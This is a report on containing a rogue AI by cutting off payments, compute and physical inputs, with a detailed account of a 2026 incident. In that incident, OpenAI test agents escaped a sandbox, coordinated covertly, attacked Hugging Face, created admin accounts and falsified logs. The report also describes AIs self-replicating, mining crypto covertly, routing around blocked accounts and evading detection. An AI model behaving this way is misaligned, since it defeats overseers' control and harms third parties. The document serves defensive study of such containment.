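# Choosing between financial, compute and physical chokepoints to contain a rogue AI

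## What a rogue AI needs and where supply can be cut

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and everyone else. The broader term is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems run "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that ignores an instruction but stops when its user closes the program does not meet the second condition. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect an escaped AI, reports that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others take it as a serious possibility.

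Most research on rogue AI tries to prevent it, mainly through how developers train and test models. Containment assumes that prevention has failed. It relies on the fact that an AI that nobody controls still needs computers, electricity, network connections and usually money, and that the companies and utilities that supply these can refuse to. A chokepoint is a point of supply where a few parties can observe a needed resource and withhold it. A lever is a way of denying a resource at a chokepoint. Financial levers block payments and freeze funds, compute levers close accounts and stop machines at firms that rent out computers, and physical levers restrict power, networks, chips and other goods.

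### The chain of supply

Above all, a defender wants to keep an AI system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from escaping. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware, but the weights do nothing by themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing models for dangerous abilities, counts a replica as complete only if it also includes the application code and the runtime environment (the software the model needs to run). A copy is one running instance of the AI that can act by itself. The same weights can support any number of copies, and stopping one leaves the rest running.

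Copies of a rogue AI need computers, and few people own the kind that runs a large model well. The usual source is a compute provider, a firm that rents out computers, whether a large cloud or a small host of AI chips. Providers charge rent, so a rogue AI ordinarily needs income to get computing, computing to run copies, and copies to affect the world. Bollinger and colleagues sketch an escaped AI that earns cryptocurrency online and spends it on more machines, which run more copies that can earn more. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) focuses mainly on income, arguing that people exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services so easily that an AI able to acquire it can, for practical purposes, acquire resources in general.

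At the far end of the chain, copies of the AI act through networks, machines such as robots and factory equipment, goods they order and people they hire. Hiring has a small precedent. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on an online job site to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out (Denton, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*).

Payments already pass through a system designed to find and stop certain customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a firm to establish who a customer is before serving them. Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls also require financial firms to monitor transactions, report suspicious activity and freeze funds. The same rules can reach some cryptocurrency. For example, the company that issues a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency, can usually freeze it. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of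 England, bases his case for governing AI agents through finance on these existing controls.

An AI can skip some of the links, most importantly payment for computing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed, in a test network of deliberately vulnerable machines, that current models can set up working copies of themselves on computers nobody had rented for them. An AI may also find a free substitute. Wiblin, a podcast host, describes a test in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Opus 4.6 searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that one instead. This was a shortcut on a test, not an escape, but a payment block would leave an AI with the same problem of an empty account.

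An agent also doesn't need to hold the weights. It can buy inference, the running of a model on request, from a commercial provider, and Bollinger and colleagues note that customers can currently do this under a pseudonym. The agent then depends on the small number of cloud providers that serve the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues and the experts they interviewed consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for a rogue AI, although a rogue agent's computing is hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic. An AI that runs a downloaded model on local hardware sends no such traffic.

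Every copy of a rogue AI needs electricity and hardware. Even a copy on a hijacked server draws metered power, and the owner gets the bill. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power as the infrastructure an advanced AI depends on. He thinks it needs all five to function at global scale, but could survive in one locality or region with only some of them.

Denying an AI an input matters only if the AI needs it and every substitute is expensive, laborious or risky. Hijacked machines, for example, are free but insecure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that owners can easily expel intruders after detecting them. Forcing an AI to move from rented machines to hijacked ones therefore sets it back even if it keeps running, and the setback is greater if the owners notice quickly.

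### Why a few firms can refuse

The theory of chokepoints comes from the study of economic coercion between states. The United States can penalise foreign firms with no presence on its soil, as it did when it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this power to the shape of economic networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In large networks, a few nodes, called hubs, tend to have far more ties than the rest. A new bank gains most by joining the system that other banks already use, and running traffic through a hub costs less than maintaining links to every other bank. Hubs also have access to more information, which attracts more partners. Leaving a hub makes sense only if many others leave at the same time. This is how the world came to depend on intermediaries such as Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT,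 the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers.

A state with authority over a hub can gain two powers. Farrell and Newman call the power to see what flows through the hub the panopticon effect, and the power to cut someone off from it the chokepoint effect. A state can have one without the other. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both watch and block, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make hub firms hand over information, but it lacked domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off other states. A defender against a rogue AI could easily end up in the same position, able to see the AI at work in a provider's logs when nobody has clear authority to close the account.

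Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, by contrast, expected several competing hubs, and imbalances between countries that would shrink as the gaps in the network filled in. Farrell and Newman reply that the imbalances reinforce themselves, though they allow that networks may change in the longer term. They also say their argument doesn't apply to trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. That probably includes much of what an AI might want to buy, such as ordinary electronics, although the payment may still go through a hub.

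The analogy with sanctions is also weaker because a rogue AI may be harder to identify. Banks generally know which other banks are Iranian, but a rogue AI might hold an account in the name of a person or a company. The power to refuse service is of little use until someone works out which customers to refuse, so identity checks matter more here than they do against a country.

### What makes a resource governable

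Sastry and colleagues ask why governments should regulate AI through compute, meaning computing power, when they could regulate data or algorithms. They answer with four properties:

- Detectability: outsiders can notice the resource in use. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw dozens of megawatts.
- Excludability: whoever holds the resource can keep others from using it. In the crudest case, the owner of a chip disconnects it.
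- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify how much of it someone has.
- Concentrated supply: few firms provide it. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

They rate compute high on all four criteria. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability, so a defender who has lost the weights has good reason to target the hardware they run on.

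Those high ratings for compute apply to big data centres, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that running a single copy of an AI takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training requires, and they consider it extremely difficult to find out which computers are running one. A rogue AI would be this small and hard to find, at least until it grows.

Denton claims all four properties for finance. He is plainly right about quantity, since a payment is already a number. His claim about detection is more doubtful, because agent commerce (the buying, selling and paying that AI agents do for people or firms) makes a rogue AI's cloud bill look like any other agent's. Stricter filters catch more bad cases but also produce more false positives, which are lawful agents or customers that a firm wrongly flags or blocks. Physical inputs vary too much for a single rating, since advanced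 chips come from very few makers and ordinary goods come from thousands.

| Resource | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Medium: firms see payments, but rogue and lawful agents look alike | High at regulated firms, low for cryptocurrency that no company can freeze | High | High for banks and card networks, lower for cryptocurrency |
| Compute | High for large clusters, low for a single copy | High once the owner knows | High | High for chips and large clouds, lower for small hosts |
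| Physical inputs | High for large power loads, low for ordinary goods | High for grid power, though a cut also hits neighbours | High for power and chips | High for advanced chips, low for ordinary goods |

### How fast, how hidden, how many

Whether a given chokepoint works against a rogue AI depends largely on how fast the AI gathers resources, how well it hides, and how many copies of itself it runs.

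Bollinger and colleagues think an AI could gather resources in hours, whereas a human cyber campaign takes weeks or months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. Both could be true if control erodes over years and is finally lost within hours. For financial levers, the time that matters is the AI's runway, which is how long it can keep running on the money and prepaid computing it already holds. Suppose an AI has paid $6,000 in advance for machines that cost $200 a day. Blocking all its later payments would not stop those machines for thirty days. The AI may also be able to lower its daily cost. Bollinger and colleagues describe a trial in which an agent, told to build and publish a phone app, cut its own operating costs tenfold without being prompted to. The same saving would extend the runway from thirty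 days to three hundred.

If a rogue AI operates in secret, detecting it is more useful than blocking it, at least at first, because a firm cannot refuse a customer it has not identified. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can see less of an agent when it moves from a commercial cloud to a mix of cloud and local machines, and less still when it uses only local machines. They also expect a more capable AI to pace its activity and disguise it as legitimate.

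Air and colleagues observe that defenders cannot contain a self-spreading agent at a single point because they must disable every copy. Success therefore depends on the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders find and shut down each day. If they remove 10% of the copies each day while the AI adds 15%, the population grows however many machines they seize. But if the copies share a dependency, such as an account, freezing it can hurt all of them.

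Gruetzemacher describes four cases to which these questions can be applied. He first separates out accidental loss of control, which results from how systems interact, without any AI working against its overseers. He sorts the adversarial cases by the AI's capability and its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure. His responses escalate with severity, from isolating one system to shutting down power.

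- A nuisance rogue is low on both scales. It resists shutdown and could do significant harm, but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain. It may be fast or slow, and ordinary account closures should usually be enough.
- The self-exfiltration window is the short period after a highly capable AI has gained its independence and before it has built backup infrastructure. Speed is everything here. The AI still depends on computers and networks that defenders can identify, and its copies are few.
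- A swarm of replicating agents consists of modestly or moderately capable copies spread over clouds, consumer devices and other small machines. No single copy is sophisticated. The difficulty is their number, together with their ability to replicate and adapt as defenders remove them.
- An entrenched rogue AI is highly capable, deeply embedded and actively resisting control. Gruetzemacher labels this case simply "rogue AI", though he also uses the term more broadly. He expects such a system to prepare for containment in advance, and it may control money or physical assets of its own.

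Neither of his scales measures secrecy, but entrenchment is some evidence of it. An AI that is deeply embedded in critical infrastructure probably spent a long time getting there without being noticed by anyone who had the power to refuse it.

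## Cutting off payments

A payment passes through several firms, and more than one of them may be able to stop it. Governments developed most of these firms' controls to catch drug traffickers, tax evaders and terrorists, so almost all the evidence on how well the controls might work against a rogue AI comes from cases involving human offenders.

### From opening an account to cashing out

A bank can first refuse a customer when they apply for an account. It checks identity documents and, if the applicant is a company, often has to find out who owns it. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes how the US Treasury added the duty to identify company owners because people were hiding behind shell corporations. These checks would still miss a rogue AI that acts through a company or through a real person with genuine papers, who may not know they are working for an AI. In 2016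 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that promotes anti-money-laundering rules, called poor information about company owners a major gap in the American system. It also found that the rules placed too few duties on lawyers, accountants and many company service providers.

Once the account is open, the bank sees amounts, dates and counterparties. American financial firms have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, and Congress banned splitting large sums to avoid the reports after customers began doing so. The buyer's bank can also refuse a card purchase on the spot. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of how sellers of counterfeit goods get paid, lists the information the bank can use to decide, including the size of the purchase, the seller's country and a code for the seller's line of business. But a bank mostly can't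 see what a purchase is for. It can tell that a customer rents servers, but not what runs on them.

If something looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The report gives investigators a lead but doesn't stop the payment. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at the six agencies that use the reports most, and 72% said they had drawn on bank reporting in existing cases. The volume of reports is a problem, though. Firms filed just over 60,000 in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022, and Judge and Kashyap can't tell from the data how much of the growth reflects more fraud, better detection or banks filing to protect themselves.

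Reports seem more useful when banks know what to look for. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FinCEN analysed 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 cited guidance that FinCEN had already sent out. FinCEN could issue similar guidance about rogue AI, but someone would first have to work out what a rogue AI's payments look like.

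A bank can also close an account, and a card network can get a seller's account closed. A card sale involves the buyer, the buyer's bank, the network, the seller's bank and the seller. The seller's bank is liable when buyers dispute their charges, so it vets sellers, charges risky ones more and commonly holds back 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days. The network can fine that bank and, as a last resort, take away its right to open accounts for sellers. The person or program behind a closed account can still apply elsewhere under another name. Closing accounts also tends to push money towards less careful firms. Judge and Kashyap report that American money transmitters and similar businesses, which the tax agency supervises, face much weaker oversight than banks.

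The issuer of a stablecoin can see every address that holds its token and every transfer between them, because the ledger is public, but it can't see the holders' names. The program that runs the token usually lets the issuer block an address, and in some cases confiscate the tokens held there. But someone has to tell the issuer which address to block, and a freeze doesn't affect money that the holder has already swapped for a cryptocurrency with no issuer. Bill Marino and Ari Juels, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, take the continued popularity of stablecoins with money launderers as a sign that freezing has limits.

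Exchanges, crypto cash machine operators and firms that hold customers' crypto can connect an address to a name if they follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They can then identify a suspect to investigators and refuse to turn the suspect's tokens into dollars. These checks miss anyone who uses an exchange with lax checks, mixes their funds with other people's to hide the trail, or never cashes out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that FinCEN's 2013 guidance counts exchangers as money transmitters, but not people who merely hold and spend virtual currency. If an AI holds the keys to its own wallet, there may be no firm legally required to check who the holder is.

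### Denton's argument and the need for money

In September 2025 Denton argued on the Bank of England's staff blog, in a personal capacity, that controls like these could become one of the most effective ways to govern AI agents. His case has four premises:

1. AI agents need access to finance to act at scale.
2. Finance runs through a small number of firms.
3. Those firms can withdraw access, and can restore it if the fear proves exaggerated.
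4. Crypto is no escape, because its users still have to deal with regulated exchanges.

He concludes that withdrawing access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". He thinks enforcement can be imperfect as long as it is centralised enough to create sufficient friction. Most of his proposals, such as registering the wallets that agents control, concern lawful agents. A rogue AI would presumably not register, so containing it this way would depend on ordinary firms noticing it and refusing to deal with it.

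Denton supports the premise about scale by arguing that money lets an agent hire people for tasks it can't do, buy computing to replicate itself and advertise to change what people think of AI. But an AI may get computing without paying, and money without having customers. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

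A more basic problem is that serious harm can be cheap. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004) examined al Qaeda's finances for the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission's staff estimated that the plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000, the vast majority of it from al Qaeda. The staff put the group's budget before the attacks at $30 million a year, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Terror on a Budget*. The plot took nearly two years and used less than 1% of the group's budget over that time. The staff concluded that if one source of funds had dried up, al Qaeda could easily have found enough elsewhere. It also had several ways to move money, including couriers, banks and informal brokers known as hawaladars.

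Unlike a terrorist cell, a rogue AI has to keep paying rent on its machines, but the sums may be just as small. An AI that rents machines for $200 a day could run for about five and a half years on $400,000. At that rate, however, ten thousand copies would need $2 million a day, which is much harder to earn and spend without any bank, exchange or supplier asking questions. Denton's premise is therefore fairly convincing for an AI trying to expand through the market, but weak for one that needs only a few copies and a modest sum to do what it wants.

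### The spam sellers' banks

The best evidence that denying payment can work comes from email spam. Most spam for pills, fake watches and pirated software advertised online shops run by sponsors, who took the payments and shipped the goods. The spammers earned a commission, often 30 to 50% of the sale, for sending customers. These businesses were illegal or close to it, hid behind thousands of web addresses, and had survived years of filtering and takedowns.

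In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find which of spammers' suppliers would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Their software visited the sites and grouped them by the sponsor behind them. They then bought goods from the sites, using a new prepaid Visa card for each purchase. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the seller's bank.

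Researchers studying spam-advertised goods got records for 76 purchases, and only 13 banks appeared in them. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Web hosts and domain registrars were also concentrated, but less so; one Russian registrar accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains. The larger difference was in how hard they were to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar in bulk and rent a new server on demand. A new account for taking card payments required fees, paperwork and days or weeks of waiting, and the researchers found no provider willing to supply one in under five days. They kept buying for four months after the study and found that many sellers were still using the same banks. Nearly all the sellers that had moved went to other banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

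That was a calculation of what would happen if banks refused the payments, since hardly anyone had tried it. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that cutting spammers off from those banks might not end spam. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and much of their spam didn't sell goods directly.

McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, observed what happened in practice. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making test purchases and sending the evidence to the card networks. The networks identified the bank that had processed the payment and demanded that it act or face fines. The researchers tracked 40 sponsors, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, for over two years. They tried to place 676 orders, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also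 obtained details of about 170 complaints, so they could compare payment accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that hadn't.

Accounts that drew complaints usually disappeared within a month. The researchers then looked at what became of the next purchase from the same sponsor after any account had gone out of use:

| Next purchase from the same sponsor | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
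|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly forced sellers to change banks and had little effect on how often they stopped selling altogether. Sellers moved even though they probably lost whatever the old bank was holding back, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

These averages combine two trades with very different results. Software sellers stopped selling after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints (38%), compared with 18% of those that didn't. For drug sellers, the figures were 13% and 18%. The numbers are small and the brand owners didn't choose their targets at random, but what people in the business wrote fits the same pattern. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote of the software trade, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". McCoy and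 colleagues attribute this to one software company that pursued every seller and then every new account those sellers opened, so any bank taking them on could expect trouble. Complaints against drug sellers were less consistent, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable.

Sellers adapted. Two software shops kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or asked for identity documents to weed out test buyers, but this also drove off real customers. One marketer said only about 10% of orders were going through. In 2010 close to 90% of drug sales carried the correct code for pharmacies, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in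 Spain. Sellers that lost their card accounts tried bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, but this reportedly didn't work, at least for the software sellers.

Together the two studies support Denton's premises about concentration and withdrawal. They also show that cutting off payments takes a lot of work, since the defender has to keep finding the new accounts. A rogue AI's accounts would probably be harder to find. Spam sellers had to advertise to strangers, so anyone could find a shop, buy something and learn which bank it used. An AI doing freelance programming for a few clients wouldn't be so exposed. The sellers also had to rely on cards because their customers were ordinary people who expected to pay that way, whereas an AI could look for clients who prefer crypto.

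A payment cutoff might hurt an AI more than a criminal business in one respect. A business with a million dollars in reserve can wait for a new bank account, but an AI that pays for its rented machines from each day's earnings loses them if the gap is too long.

### How much criminal money gets stopped

The spam campaigns targeted particular sellers, but AML controls in general have to find offenders among all of a bank's customers, and their record looks far worse. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, pooled earlier estimates and put the criminal money available for laundering through the financial system at about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output. It concluded that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1% of laundered proceeds, probably around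 0.2%. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) put the share at less than 0.1%, based on about $3 billion recovered from an estimated $3 trillion a year, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). The highest estimate Judge and Kashyap found is 1.1%, from the European police agency Europol in 2016.

The exact numbers are unreliable because governments know roughly what they seize, but the total amount of criminal money is largely conjecture. Pietschmann and Walker say that no method is a gold standard, and Pol calls the data poorly validated and his own findings not definitive. More fundamentally, Judge and Kashyap argue that the share seized is a poor measure of success. If controls deterred most crime, there would be little left to seize. A weak system could also seize large sums simply because so much criminal money was passing through it.

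Deterrence is unlikely to explain figures this low, though. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, observes that laundering has not meaningfully declined after decades of effort. Its scale is still broadly in line with old estimates of 2 to 5% of world output, which are also rough but give no sign of a large fall. Judge and Kashyap themselves think the American system is clearly better than nothing but falls far short of what it could do.

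How well defenders can cut off a rogue AI's payments depends on whether they know whom they are looking for. By March 2023 the United States, the European Union and their partners had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion belonging to Russians under sanctions. That is many times what Pol estimates authorities recover from all criminals in a year, although a freeze is less final than a confiscation, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable. The sanctions lists named their targets, whereas an unidentified rogue AI is in the position of an ordinary money launderer, who usually succeeds.

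Payment records may be most useful as leads for investigators, and seizure rates don't measure that either. Roth and colleagues describe following the money as a particularly powerful tool, though one among many, for identifying terrorists and their sympathisers. Once investigators suspect that an account belongs to a rogue AI, they could likewise trace its payments to the servers the AI rents and the people it hires, even if no bank blocks anything.

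### Agents that pay in crypto

Denton's remaining premise is that crypto users still have to pass through the regulated financial system. He argues that most meaningful economic activity, including procurement and hiring, is still tied to that system, so the points where people exchange crypto for ordinary money remain chokepoints. He also expects crypto to become more concentrated, because complex networks tend to, with exchanges and stablecoin issuers as the new hubs.

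Marino and Juels made the opposite case two months earlier, in July 2025. They accept that authorities can sometimes exert control through exchanges. But an agent may learn to use exchanges with poor checks, and as more businesses accept stablecoins directly, it may not need an exchange at all. Nobody can ordinarily reverse or halt a transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records crypto payments. They also worry about smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. In their example, an agent told to increase its crypto holdings decides to launch a pyramid scheme through a smart contract. In most cases nobody could delete the contract, so it might keep attracting victims and sending the agent their money after the fraud came to light. A contract can also guarantee payment to a supplier, who then has less reason to care who the buyer is.

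They concede that public ledgers can help investigators trace payments, that stablecoins come with controls, and that Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has rolled back its history at least once. In an August 2026 survey that Juels co-edited, Allen and colleagues wrote that crypto still lacks significant traction in payments. So Denton is probably right about most of what an AI might want to buy today. He qualifies his premise with "at least at present", and it will weaken if more suppliers are willing to accept tokens and keep them.

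Computing is the supply that matters most, and software can already buy things online without a bank. One way is x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. When an agent requests something from a server, such as a data file, the server replies with a price. The agent then sends a second request with a signed payment from its wallet, and the server delivers. Because this requires neither a card nor a merchant account, it bypasses the banks and card networks that were the chokepoints in the spam cases. The stablecoin issuer can still freeze the agent's wallet.

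In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil released the Automaton, an agent built on x402 that must earn enough to cover its own running costs. According to Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, the Automaton wakes at set intervals, looks for work and checks its wallet. It cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. Sigil's project, Conway, also offers a marketplace called Conway Cloud, where an agent can rent servers and buy access to AI models with stablecoins. It requires no account, no KYC and no human to register. Sigil called the Automaton the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". But Christopher wrote in the week of the launch that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud delivered at any meaningful scale.

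Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that agents like this lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. He wants Ethereum to provide guardrails for AI instead. Nader Dabit, a software developer, replied that crypto has always advanced through odd experiments that made sense only later. Christopher partly agreed with both and wanted such agents tested in controlled settings.

A person chooses to launch the Automaton, so it isn't a rogue AI, but it is the kind of agent that cutting off payments should affect most. It has no employer to cover its bills, and it is programmed to stop when its balance reaches zero. Freezing its wallet would stop it once it had used up any computing it had already bought. Because the code is open source, someone could remove the rule about stopping at zero, but the agent would still need a way to pay for its servers.

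However, several of the usual checks are missing. Conway Cloud doesn't ask who its customers are, and no bank sees the agent's purchases. If the agent earns stablecoins and spends them on the same marketplace, it may never use an exchange. That leaves the stablecoin issuer, which would need to know which address to freeze, and Conway Cloud, which could refuse to serve the agent.

An agent may also run out of money even if nobody cuts off its payments. Marino and Juels describe early cases of agents that held crypto, with very mixed results. Terminal of Truths promoted a joke token in its wallet until the holding was worth over $1 million. AIxbt sent $100,000 of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had slipped it a malicious command. Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

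## Shutting down accounts and machines at compute providers

If a bank blocks a rogue AI's payments, the AI can keep running on computing it has already bought, but a compute provider can switch off a machine even if the customer has paid months in advance. The provider first has to identify the right machine, which can be slow even for a company looking at its own computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, and OpenAI didn't begin shutting the test down until eight days later.

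### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with the research model responsible for most of the activity. The agents got out of the sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

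*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a message board they had improvised, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, most of which achieved nothing. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

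| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared software service; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
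| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests, and agents are back on the internet within a day |
| July 11 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | The last agent action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping test runs at 17:37 |
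| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test from running |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down the known work on the research model's family and locked away the weights |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model that it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort real security alerts from noise. The company removed the agents' footholds, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, but it isn't clear that this ended the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, after which the attack wound down, and its investigators don't know why. OpenAI's shutdown can't have ended the attack, because it came six days after the last action Hugging Face recorded.

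There was apparently no payment that anyone could have blocked. OpenAI's detailed timeline lists no purchase, and OpenAI was already paying for the computers the agents ran on. The agents also used free web services, login credentials that other people had exposed online, and a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents got into four accounts on four services.

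The agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days, but OpenAI could regain control without much difficulty because it owned the machines and held the weights. This should have been one of the easiest cases for containing an AI by cutting off its compute, yet the response was slow.

### The steps of a shutdown

A shutdown normally starts with a warning sign, such as unusual log-ins or network traffic, or a victim's complaint. The provider then traces the activity to its source, suspends the account, stops the machines, saves evidence and warns other providers. A developer running its own model can also monitor the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), which a firm that only rents out machines ordinarily can't see.

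OpenAI had several signals before the break-in. The staff who handled the June alert worked out that agents were using the shared software service as a message board, but OpenAI says this wasn't apparent to the leaders who dealt with the July outage. So the earlier failure was less about detection than about deciding who had to be told and when a test had to stop. Detection is also far from solved. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a trial of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time.

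Once a provider has a signal, it has to connect the activity to a customer or a model. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced, and both companies had seen the same outside account in their investigations. Until then, they had not known they were investigating the same incident.

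Attribution can also identify the wrong party. Modal's records would have linked the agents' activity to the customer whose program they had taken over. Closing that customer's account would have deprived the agents of a base, but it would have punished another victim and left the agents running at OpenAI.

The provider then chooses how much to suspend. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. Halting one session does little harm if the alarm is false, but an agent with other sessions can carry on. Suspending the whole account is more likely to work, but it also stops everything else the customer was doing. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that banks are making backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut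 down an agent. A provider can more easily act before it is certain the alarm is real if its customers have such plans.

Suspending an account doesn't necessarily stop its machines, since a running program may not need to log in again. OpenAI began stopping test runs five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. They also solved one of their assigned challenges three minutes before the shutdown began.

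Stopping the running agents isn't enough if other agents can use what they left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they also disabled 311 folders of shared software that agents had used for messages.

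Wiping a machine destroys the evidence on it, so the provider should save its disk and logs first. The provider can disconnect the machine from the network before saving them, so that the agent can't use the delay. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the program hosted on Modal and used them to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face through files it had preserved. Such records aren't fully reliable, because some of the agents worked on falsifying their own. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

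Responders also have to analyze the evidence quickly. Hugging Face first tried using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyze the logs, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

The last step is to warn the other companies the agent has used or might turn to. Hugging Face alerted law enforcement, and OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, other affected parties and the maker of the shared software. OpenAI could send its warnings only after working out whom its agents had attacked. A provider that finds a rogue AI renting its machines would face a harder problem, because the next provider the AI turns to may have no sign of trouble yet.

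### Making the shutdown automatic

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the chain of thought to many more tests and training runs, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

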